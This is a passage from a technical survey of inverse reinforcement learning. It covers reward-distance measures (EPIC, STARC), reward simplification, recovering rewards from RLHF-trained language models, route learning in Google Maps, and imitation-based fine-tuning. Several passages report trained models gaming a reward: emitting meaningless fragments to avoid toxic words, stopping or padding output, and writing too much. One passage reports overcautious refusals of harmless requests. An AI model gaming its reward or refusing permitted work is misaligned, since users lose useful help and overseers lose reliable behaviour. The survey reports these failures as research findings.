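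In the two-state environment, suppose each step earns a reward of 1 if it starts in B and 0 if it starts in A, and γ = 0.9. Adding shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 gives the third column of the table.

| Step | Original reward | After shaping | EPIC's standard form | Sparsest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.47 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| B to A | 1 | −9 | −0.45 | 0 |
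| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

All four rewards rank policies the same way under any dynamics. Yet a person reading the shaped one would probably conclude that the agent is rewarded for crossing to B and is indifferent to staying there. To remedy this, researchers have proposed measuring the distance between rewards in a way that ignores shaping, or looking for the simplest equivalent reward. The last two columns show the results of these two methods.

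### Distances that ignore shaping

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ m(s′) − m(s) − γ M

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state, and M is the average of m over random states. If shaping raises Φ(s′), R(s, a, s′) goes up and γ m(s′) goes down by the same amount, so the change cancels. For the shaped reward in the table, m(A) is 4.5, m(B) is −4.5 and M is 0. The step from A to B therefore gets 9 − 4.05 − 4.5 = 0.45, the same result as starting from the original reward.

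EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, which also removes differences in scale:

distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, opposite rewards at distance 1 and uncorrelated ones at 0.71.

The measured distance between two rewards depends on which transitions the comparison covers. For the log π reward and the state-only reward that fits the same expert, the distance is 0 if the comparison covers only steps that are possible in the expert's environment, but 0.71 if it gives equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state. Someone who plans to use the reward under new dynamics therefore has to include transitions in the comparison that the expert could not have made.

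Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits the return lost by optimising one instead of the other, even under new dynamics, provided the transitions used to measure the distance cover those the best policies make. The bound is loose. With two states, two actions, uniform coverage, γ at 0.9 and rewards of 1 or −1, it is useful only if the distance is below about 0.016.

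In practice the distance was more informative than this. Gleave and colleagues learned several rewards in Fu and colleagues' maze, measured how far each was from the true reward on randomly chosen actions, and trained new policies on each learned reward.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Return of policy trained alongside | Return after retraining | Return after retraining with moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
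| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, action-dependent | 0.78 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both AIRL policies looked fine in training, but their rewards were far from the true reward and failed even in the original maze. This conflicts with Fu and colleagues' result that the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward after the wall moved. Gleave and colleagues suggest that their AIRL rewards were reasonable only on the transitions the original policy made.

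The "Mirage" reward was designed to differ from the true reward in a way the distance measure would miss. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random actions rarely lead there, so the measured distance was tiny. The distance rose to 0.40 when random actions were mixed with the expert's. Any inspection that samples a reward's outputs can miss an error in places it doesn't sample.

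EPIC has a related weakness. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the averages in the standard form include transitions absent from the training data, where a learned reward may be inaccurate.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that take the dynamics into account. One version replaces each reward with

c(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] − V(s)

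where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow the fixed policy than to follow that policy from the start. The method divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two rescaled rewards.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same way in that environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the distance limits the worst possible loss from both sides:

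L × distance ≤ worst-case loss ≤ U × distance

L and U are constants for the environment. The loss is the drop in true return from switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the other reward, divided by the gap between the best and worst true returns. EPIC's bound depends instead on the size of the reward values. Shaping the original reward in the table makes it nine times larger by that measure, although the task is unchanged.

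The STARC distance between the log π and state-only rewards is 0 in the expert's environment. After the swap in A, it is 1.41, on a scale where exactly opposite rewards are 2 apart. An auditor therefore has to calculate this distance for the environment where the reward will be used.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for this version of STARC and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates were less reliable in a continuous task with a simulated arm. A shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0, but its estimated distance was 0.90, more than half the 1.71 estimated for the true reward's exact opposite. The ranking of the rewards was still correct.

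All these measurements need the true reward for comparison, but people usually turn to IRL because they can't write that reward down. For such cases, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards learned by different methods, because they expect a larger group to be more likely to be right. Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share an assumption, such as that the reward depends only on the state.

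### Rewriting a reward into a simpler one

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, look for a version of the reward that people can read without a true reward to compare it with. They train a potential Φ to minimise a cost J:

minimise over Φ: J( r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) )

One choice of J is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are zero on most steps. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours rewards that vary smoothly. The method adds only potential shaping, so the best policy stays the same whatever the environment's dynamics.

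The last column of the two-state table shows the result of minimising the average absolute reward. The reward is 0 for moving between states, 0.47 for staying in B and −0.47 for staying in A. It differs from the original reward but expresses the same goal, and it is much easier to read than the shaped version.

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on grids where they had disguised a known reward with shaping, including random shaping, and it recovered something close to the original. They then applied it to learned rewards. Rewards learned from comparisons remained noisy in the grids, with the goal only somewhat easier to see, but became noticeably simpler in a task about driving a car up a hill. The rewards that AIRL learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward, and no shaping could remove the difference.

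Jenner and Gleave conclude that the reward AIRL learned differed from the true reward by more than shaping. The noise that shaping couldn't remove is probably real error. But the reward recovered from demonstrations was unreadable even on 10 by 10 grids with one simple goal, which is about the easiest case for reading a reward.

For a reward used only in one known environment, Jenner and Gleave would allow more changes, including moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. These changes could simplify the reward further, but they could also mislead someone studying the expert. In the two-state environment, they could turn the log π reward into the state-only reward, which would make an expert who cared only about the actions appear to want to be in B.

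### Reconstructing the objectives of language models

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's judgements of replies, then train the language model to score well on it. An outsider sees only the replies. Several research groups have treated the trained model as the expert and tried to recover the reward in cases where they already knew it.

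In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. A toxicity classifier supplied the true reward. They then fitted a new reward to score the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones. On a balanced test set of 500 sentences, the new reward classified 84.2 percent correctly for the smaller model and 88.5 percent for the larger.

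These figures measure how well the recovered reward detects toxicity, which is not quite the same as how well it matches the true reward. The recovered reward agreed with the test labels slightly more often than the classifier used in training did. The researchers also knew which objective to look for and chose examples to suit it, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to guess.

When Joselowitz and colleagues retrained the smaller model on the recovered reward, its share of toxic replies to one set of prompts fell from 12.4 to 6.2 percent. The share after the original training was 6.7 percent. The larger model is a weaker test because the original training had reduced its share only from 23.7 to 22.2 percent.

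Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight rewards that classified sentences about equally well but gave very different scores. Some penalised toxic text heavily, and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see these as different possible human preferences. However, part of the difference may not reflect preferences, because adding a constant to every score can turn a reward for harmless text into a penalty for toxic text without changing the ranking of replies.

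*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Each reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model, and the weights that best explain the trained model's replies become more probable. In a toxicity task, the recovered reward ranked the trained model's reply above the original model's in 75.2 percent of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3 percent for one with 8 billion. In a helpfulness task, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 percent.

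Bou and colleagues updated the distribution in five rounds. A model retrained on the first round's reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words but are meaningless. Retraining on rewards from later rounds did not cause this, and it reduced toxicity about as much as retraining on the true reward did. The distribution narrowed from round to round, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that less ambiguity remains, but a narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong reward, for example if no weighted sum of these features matches the true one.

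In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) give extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They report that this recovers the true reward more accurately than standard IRL, with STARC as one of their measures. They also prove that requiring a wider margin on such pairs shrinks the set of rewards that fit. This result is weaker than it sounds because multiplying a reward by a large enough number satisfies any margin. Apart from ties, the requirement excludes only scaled-down copies of rewards that remain in the set.

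The largest set of known rewards comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of five existing reward models in turn. RLHF usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. If π₀ is the original model and πᴱ the fully trained one, the reward for reply y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = β log( πᴱ(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt

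This is the formula for the rewards that fit a noisy expert, applied to a single decision, with the penalty replacing the entropy bonus. V can still be chosen freely, but because nothing follows the reply, it is just one number per prompt and doesn't affect how replies to that prompt compare. So recovering a reward is much easier here than for a robot that acts over many steps.

Beigi and colleagues trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's reply when it was mixed with four replies from the original model. The network agreed with the true reward on 85.8 percent of pairs on average, ranging from 83.8 to 87.8 percent depending on the reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, new models trained on the recovered rewards won 45.8 to 49.2 percent of comparisons against the original experts, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

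The recovered reward wasn't needed if the aim was only to copy the expert. A model trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses the same pairs of replies but no separate reward network, won 49.6 percent of its comparisons, while the model trained with the recovered reward won 48.1 percent. A model trained simply to imitate the expert's replies won 38.5 percent.

The separate network gives researchers something to analyse. Beigi and colleagues split its score into many features, most of them inactive for any given reply, and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to high scores given for bad reasons. For a model that had learned to write too much, they found 22 such features, which involved elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padding. For an overcautious model, penalising the features they found cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent.

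This is the strongest evidence so far that inspecting a recovered reward can be useful. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so someone must already have noticed it. The formula also shows that the recovered reward describes how training changed the model's replies and can't reveal how the model would behave on kinds of prompts that nobody sampled. All four studies used models of at most about 8 billion parameters and scored single replies, so they don't show whether the approach works for a model that carries out long tasks.

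### Reading a distribution or a policy instead

People can also read and edit a target distribution. Ghasemipour and colleagues' simulated arms and Ni and colleagues' room-crossing agent both trained on distributions that the researchers wrote by hand. In the two-state environment, the expert spends 80 percent of its time in B, and reward shaping can't change that figure. An auditor can read how often a robot will enter an unsafe area directly from the target distribution, provided the robot matches it.

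The effects of editing a distribution are also easier to predict. Lowering B's target share from 80 to 60 percent specifies exactly how much less time the learner should spend there. Without an entropy bonus, lowering the reward for B from 1 to 0.1 would not change the best policy, because B would still be better than A. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nonetheless proposes learning a reward from expert data without training a policy, so that people can find and correct false peaks before an agent uses it.

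A distribution doesn't show why the expert goes where it does. Whoever specifies the distribution also has to know what is achievable, and may need to rewrite it when the dynamics change.

Researchers can also inspect the policy directly, without recovering a reward. Jenner and Gleave note that there has been considerably more work on interpreting policies than on interpreting rewards, including building policies from functions simple enough to read. Michaud and colleagues took their blurring method from earlier work on Atari policies. In one of the few direct comparisons, Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the affected replies. Uncertainty about the recovered reward distinguished them from other replies 86 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 55 to 58 percent for a toxicity classifier applied to the replies and 50 percent for guessing.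 But the keywords were irrelevant to toxicity, so there was little reason to expect the classifier to detect their effect. A method designed to find unusual replies would have been a fairer comparison.

Michaud and colleagues still recommend interpreting policies, because training can produce a bad policy from a good reward, and even a perfect understanding of the reward would not reveal such failures.

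## Practice in route planning, robots and language models

A reward function has to be turned into behaviour before it is useful, and the effort this takes differs greatly between fields. Route planning takes very little, because the road map gives the dynamics exactly and a standard search quickly finds the best route. A robot may have to practise, and a language model needs an expensive training run. These differences affect which methods people deploy, so a method's popularity is weak evidence that it works best.

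### A cost for every road in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) recovered a reward from trips people made using Google Maps navigation. Each road segment is a state and each permitted turn is an action. Every turn has a reward of zero or less, which acts as a penalty, and the penalties stop at the destination. The algorithm looks for penalties that explain the routes people took.

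They chose to learn a reward mainly because every trip has a different destination. A policy has to specify what to do on each segment for each possible destination. With S segments and A turns per segment, a reward table has S × A entries and a policy table has S² × A. Their road network has about 200 million segments, so at three turns each, the tables would hold 600 million rewards or 120 quadrillion action probabilities. A neural network could compress either table, but a learned policy would still have to run at every step of every requested route. The app can compute the rewards once, store them and give them to a fast search algorithm.

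The ambiguity that prevented transfer in the two-state example causes few problems on a road map. In that example, an action's effect changed, whereas a turn is defined by the segment it leads to. Without discounting, potential shaping changes a route's total reward by an amount that depends only on its start and end, so all routes between the same two points shift equally. If a road closes, the ranking of the remaining routes stays the same.

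This advantage is theoretical, and Barnes and colleagues did not test it on changed roads. They trained on some days of a two-week period and tested on others, so the test trips were new but used largely the same roads.

### Making the method fast enough

The method adjusts the reward as maximum-entropy IRL does. Each adjustment requires working out the learner's policy for the destination in question, which is slow on a large map. Barnes and colleagues reduced the work in several ways:

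- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each one in parallel.
- They merged segments that had only one exit into the next segment, and split junctions with many exits. Together these changes made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on the routes.
- They started each calculation from the cost of the best route to the destination, which an ordinary search finds cheaply. This made maximum-entropy IRL 16 percent faster.

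They also introduced an algorithm called RHIP, which assumes that drivers choose somewhat randomly among all routes for the next H steps and then follow the best route. This gives a perfect expert when H is zero, the Boltzmann-rational expert when H is one, and the entropy-regularised expert as H grows without limit. With a horizon of 10, RHIP gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing nearby options carefully and approximating the rest.

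The final model still took 1.4 years of computing time on a single graphics processor, spread over a large cluster.

### Where the improvement came from

Barnes and colleagues compared the recovered reward with two baselines, travel time alone and travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. They counted a route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The baseline with hand-tuned penalties matched 42.8 percent of driving routes worldwide and the recovered reward matched 49.6 percent, a relative gain they report as 15.9 percent. The gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24.1 percent, but they measured it only in their nine test cities because they had no worldwide data for these vehicles.

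The table gives the percentage of exact matches in the nine cities. All the recovered rewards in it come from RHIP.

| Costs used to choose the route | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3 | 45.1 |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Recovered, weighted sum of road features | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| Recovered, neural network on road features | 46.3 | 50.0 |
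| Recovered, separate number for each segment | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Recovered, network plus separate numbers | 50.3 | 55.6 |

For driving, a network that uses road features improves on the hand-tuned costs by 3.5 points, and learning a separate value for each road segment adds another 4.0. More than half the gain therefore comes from the per-segment values, which can't apply to a newly built road. The rewards also worked worse outside the region they were trained on, which Barnes and colleagues attribute to local preferences.

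The choice of IRL algorithm mattered less than the form of the reward. With the most detailed reward, a method that assumes a perfect expert got 46.8 percent of driving routes right, compared with 49.9 percent for the Boltzmann-rational model, 50.1 for the entropy-regularised one and 50.3 for RHIP. Allowing for the expert's mistakes clearly helped, but the way of modelling them made hardly any difference.

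The separate numbers were also easy to inspect, because each belongs to a place on the map. The largest ones tended to reveal errors in the map data. In Nottingham, the map had marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the learned number cancelled the resulting penalty. In Spokane, another number steered drivers away from a stretch that the map wrongly marked as drivable. A third large correction, in Syracuse, applies to a road that is only sometimes closed, and a fixed number can't reflect those changes.

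Barnes and colleagues did not compare their method with a cloned policy because of the computation policies require. Their study therefore shows that a recovered reward beats hand-tuned costs, but not that it predicts routes better than a policy would. The demonstrations probably reflect the app's earlier recommendations as well as people's own preferences, because they come from trips in navigation mode, when people are following directions.

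### Robots that go directly from sensing to action

Robots have no equivalent of the road map, on which a search can turn a reward into a new plan with little computation. Gammelli and colleagues describe a recent shift towards *end-to-end* designs, in which one model replaces the separate stages of perceiving, planning and controlling. A prominent example is the vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and instructions to actions. Such a model is a policy and does not need a separate reward to act.

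Engineers can train an end-to-end model by cloning recorded actions, by using reinforcement learning, or by starting with cloning and continuing with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, such as a hand-written score, a signal that the task succeeded, or a reward recovered from demonstrations. Wu and colleagues combined a hand-written score with a reward recovered from demonstrations for the Cassie robot. The spread of end-to-end models shows that engineers find direct policies attractive, but it does not show how those policies compare with a recovered reward.

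The theory suggests the opposite preference. According to Gammelli and colleagues, traditional factory automation succeeds by controlling the surroundings so that little varies, and in those conditions matching an expert is enough. Autonomous robots are meant for places where new situations keep arising, which is where a recovered reward should be most useful. One plausible reason for the mismatch is that a cloned policy is ready to use after training, while a recovered reward requires further practice in each new environment. *World models*, which learn to predict what a robot's surroundings will do next, could reduce that burden by letting the robot practise on predictions.

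### Fine-tuning language models by imitation

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics add that token to the end. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model to give high probability to each token of a demonstrated answer, which is behavioural cloning. Since the log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the whole answer, this training also minimises the forward KL divergence between the demonstrated answers and the model's.

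With perfect training the two distributions would match, but in practice errors build up, as with any cloned policy, because the model has to continue from its own flawed text. The Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* reports that the mismatch grows steadily as the model writes. It proposes training directly on statistics of whole passages, which would improve the match without recovering a reward.

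Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether IRL could improve on supervised fine-tuning. They rewrote IQ-Learn so that it minimises the average, over the demonstrations, of

−log π(a|s) + λ ( log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ v(s′) )²

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the earlier formula for a reward that fits a noisy expert, divided by λ, the size of the entropy bonus. The second term therefore favours small implied rewards, and because it contains v(s′), it links each token to what can follow. When λ is zero, only supervised fine-tuning is left. This version of IQ-Learn trains on the demonstrations alone, without generating any text.

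On English-to-German translation, the method raised the BLEU score on the test set from 32.3 to 34.6, using the λ that did best on separate development data. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Wulfmeier and colleagues also report small gains in summarisation and mathematics, along with more varied answers.

Letting the model learn from its own text as well made the answers more varied but hardly improved task performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues think this is because a model can't delete a bad token after writing it. They tested this on a small artificial task. When the agent could return to the right path after a mistake, learning from its own attempts raised the success rate by over 11 percent. When it couldn't, the difference was much smaller.

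They also tried GAIL, which was hard to stabilise. If the discriminator's rewards were negative, the model could learn to stop writing immediately, and if they were positive, it often wrote until it reached the length limit. This is an example of how adding a constant to the reward can change what a model learns when runs differ in length.

On a T5 model of about 3 billion parameters, one training update took 1.03 seconds for supervised fine-tuning, 1.36 for IQ-Learn and 1.41 for GAIL, which also needed about 1.82 seconds per update to generate text. Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that supervised training dominates because it is simple and easy to scale up.

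The extracted rewards were only partly informative. The total reward for a summary had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of how much it overlaps with a human-written one. For mathematics answers, the correlation with correctness was only 0.17, perhaps because correctness depends on the final number while the reward covers every token. A correlation is also much weaker evidence than a retraining test.

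### Learning a critic from expert answers

Supervised fine-tuning has a different problem when the demonstrations contain answers but not the reasoning behind them. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many to add up. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) avoid this calculation by training a critic to recognise the expert's answers. Their method, RARO, lets the model reason freely and rewards it when the critic wrongly classifies its answer as the expert's.

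In their first version, the critic saw one answer at a time. As the model improved, the critic could only guess, and its random verdicts made training unstable. In RARO, the critic sees an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, and can declare a tie. In one tested setting, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so its best strategy is to declare a tie whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55 percent. If the model matched the expert perfectly, it would receive the same reward for every tie. That reward would be no more informative than GAIL's at the end of training, but it would no longer be noisy.

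Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, on a broad set of mathematics problems, and on writing poems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first two. For poetry, it gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than an expert's. The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters and the others had 7 billion.

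| Method | Countdown | Mathematics | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward from the model's own probabilities | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reward from an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways, since it learns a critic and also trains the model to reason before it answers. The method in the third row is a cleaner comparison because it also trains the model to reason by reinforcement learning, but its reward is the probability the model gives to the expert's answer. RARO's 8.2-point lead over this method in mathematics is therefore better evidence that the critic helps.

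The critic remained useful after training. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 53.6 percent. But the critic and the model are the same network, and Cai and colleagues did not freeze the critic and use it to train a new model. They leave making the critic easier to interpret for future work.

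*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports more mixed results from a variant of AIRL applied to three models. On school mathematics problems, the version with sparse rewards beat supervised fine-tuning by 14 to 16 points. On a broad test of academic knowledge and a medical test, it scored less than 2 points higher with two of the models and 2 to 4 points lower with the third.

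In both studies, training with an answer checker usually gave the best results. A reward learned from demonstrations is therefore most attractive for tasks that have no checker, such as writing poetry, although its benefits are also hardest to measure on those tasks.

### When a learned reward adds nothing

Gains like these are puzzling, because a reward learned from a dataset can't contain more information about the task than the dataset does. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They use *preference data*, in which people choose the better of two answers, so their results apply to demonstrations only by analogy.

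Developers can train a reward model on this data first, as in RLHF, or fit the language model to it directly, as in direct preference optimisation.

The standard model of preferences says that people choose answer 1 over answer 2 with probability

1 / ( 1 + exp( r(2) − r(1) ) )

An entropy-regularised expert with α equal to 1 chooses between two actions in this way. So if people prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, a model trained on the fitted reward with the same entropy bonus also picks A 80 percent of the time, as does a model fitted directly to the preferences.

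Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policy if the available rewards are exactly the log probabilities of the available policies. The best-fitting reward is then log π, where π is the best-fitting policy, and training on log π with the entropy bonus recovers π. The proof assumes perfect training and no penalty for moving away from an original model, though they prove a similar result with such a penalty. Cloning and IRL also produce the same policy under this condition on the rewards.

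They also prove a result about SPIN, a method that learns from demonstrations by treating the expert's answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. In a simple version of SPIN, where the reward is again a log probability, the model's own answers have no effect on average because its probabilities always add up to one, so the updates are the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The model's own answers can help only if the reward has another form, as it does with a separate critic.

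### Judging may be simpler than generating

Swamy and colleagues got better results by training a language model through a reward model than by fitting it directly to preference data. They trained models to summarise online posts, using the same preference data, starting model and optimiser for both methods. The reward model was the same kind of network as the language model, with one extra layer. It ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the language model then learned from the best and the worst. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries. At 1.4 billion parameters, it preferred the directly fitted model's summaries in 49.7 percent of comparisons, or 52.2 percent after a second pass over the data. The figure was 56.1 percent for training through the reward model, and 59.3 percent for using the reward model to improve the directly fitted model.

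Swamy and colleagues tested simpler explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second stage barely helped, which suggests that extra samples alone don't explain it. The gain also persisted when all the preference data came from a single model, so it did not depend on more varied data. Separate reward models predicted unseen preferences better than rewards calculated from a policy's probabilities, even when both used the same data.

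Their preferred explanation is that a good reward model can be simpler than a good policy. In a maze, a reward model only has to recognise a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy needs the right direction at every point. If networks learn simple functions from less data, training the reward model will produce a simple rule that fits people's choices. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for such a rule, instead of all possible policies. The log probability of a token is as hard to learn as the policy itself, because it depends on everything that could follow the token.

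Two experiments made judging a summary about as hard as writing one. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, and adding the reward model raised the win rate from 21.9 to 23.2 percent, a far smaller gain than before. In the second, the true reward was the overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a perfect judge would have needed to know the reference text. Adding the reward model gave no improvement in this case.

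Both results fit the explanation, but neither is decisive. Very short summaries also leave little room for errors to build up, so other explanations that depend on length would predict the same result. In the second experiment, the reward model may have been unable to predict the hidden text, and a poor reward model wouldn't help whichever explanation is right. A third finding supports the explanation more directly. Reward models much smaller than the language model chose the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the language model's size.

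If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear with enough data, because the data would then determine the right policy everywhere. Swamy and colleagues found that the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points across the amounts of data they tested. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to close the gap.

### From preferences back to demonstrations

Joshi and colleagues prove a related result for demonstrations in single-step tasks. If the expert always answers correctly, assuming that the reward comes from a small set is a weaker requirement than assuming that the expert's policy does. Any small set of policies can be turned into an equally small set of rewards by giving a reward of 1 to each answer a policy might produce. But even a single reward can allow a very large number of policies. If a question has ten correct answers, an expert could choose evenly among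 any non-empty group of them, which allows 1,023 different policies under one reward, and over a billion if there are three such questions.

Preference data includes answers that people rejected, while demonstrations contain only good ones. A critic trained on demonstrations therefore has to use the learner's answers as its bad examples, and it may learn to recognise the expert's style instead of the quality of the answer.

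Cai and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of the critic's judgments matters. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, RARO solved 41.3 percent of the mathematics problems, but only 35.9 percent when the critic judged without reasoning first, about the same as the 35.7 percent for supervised fine-tuning. At the same model size, RARO beat supervised fine-tuning by 13.7 points on Countdown, where checking an answer takes a little arithmetic, and by 5.6 points on the mathematics problems, where checking often means solving the problem again. Swamy and colleagues' explanation predicts this pattern, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.
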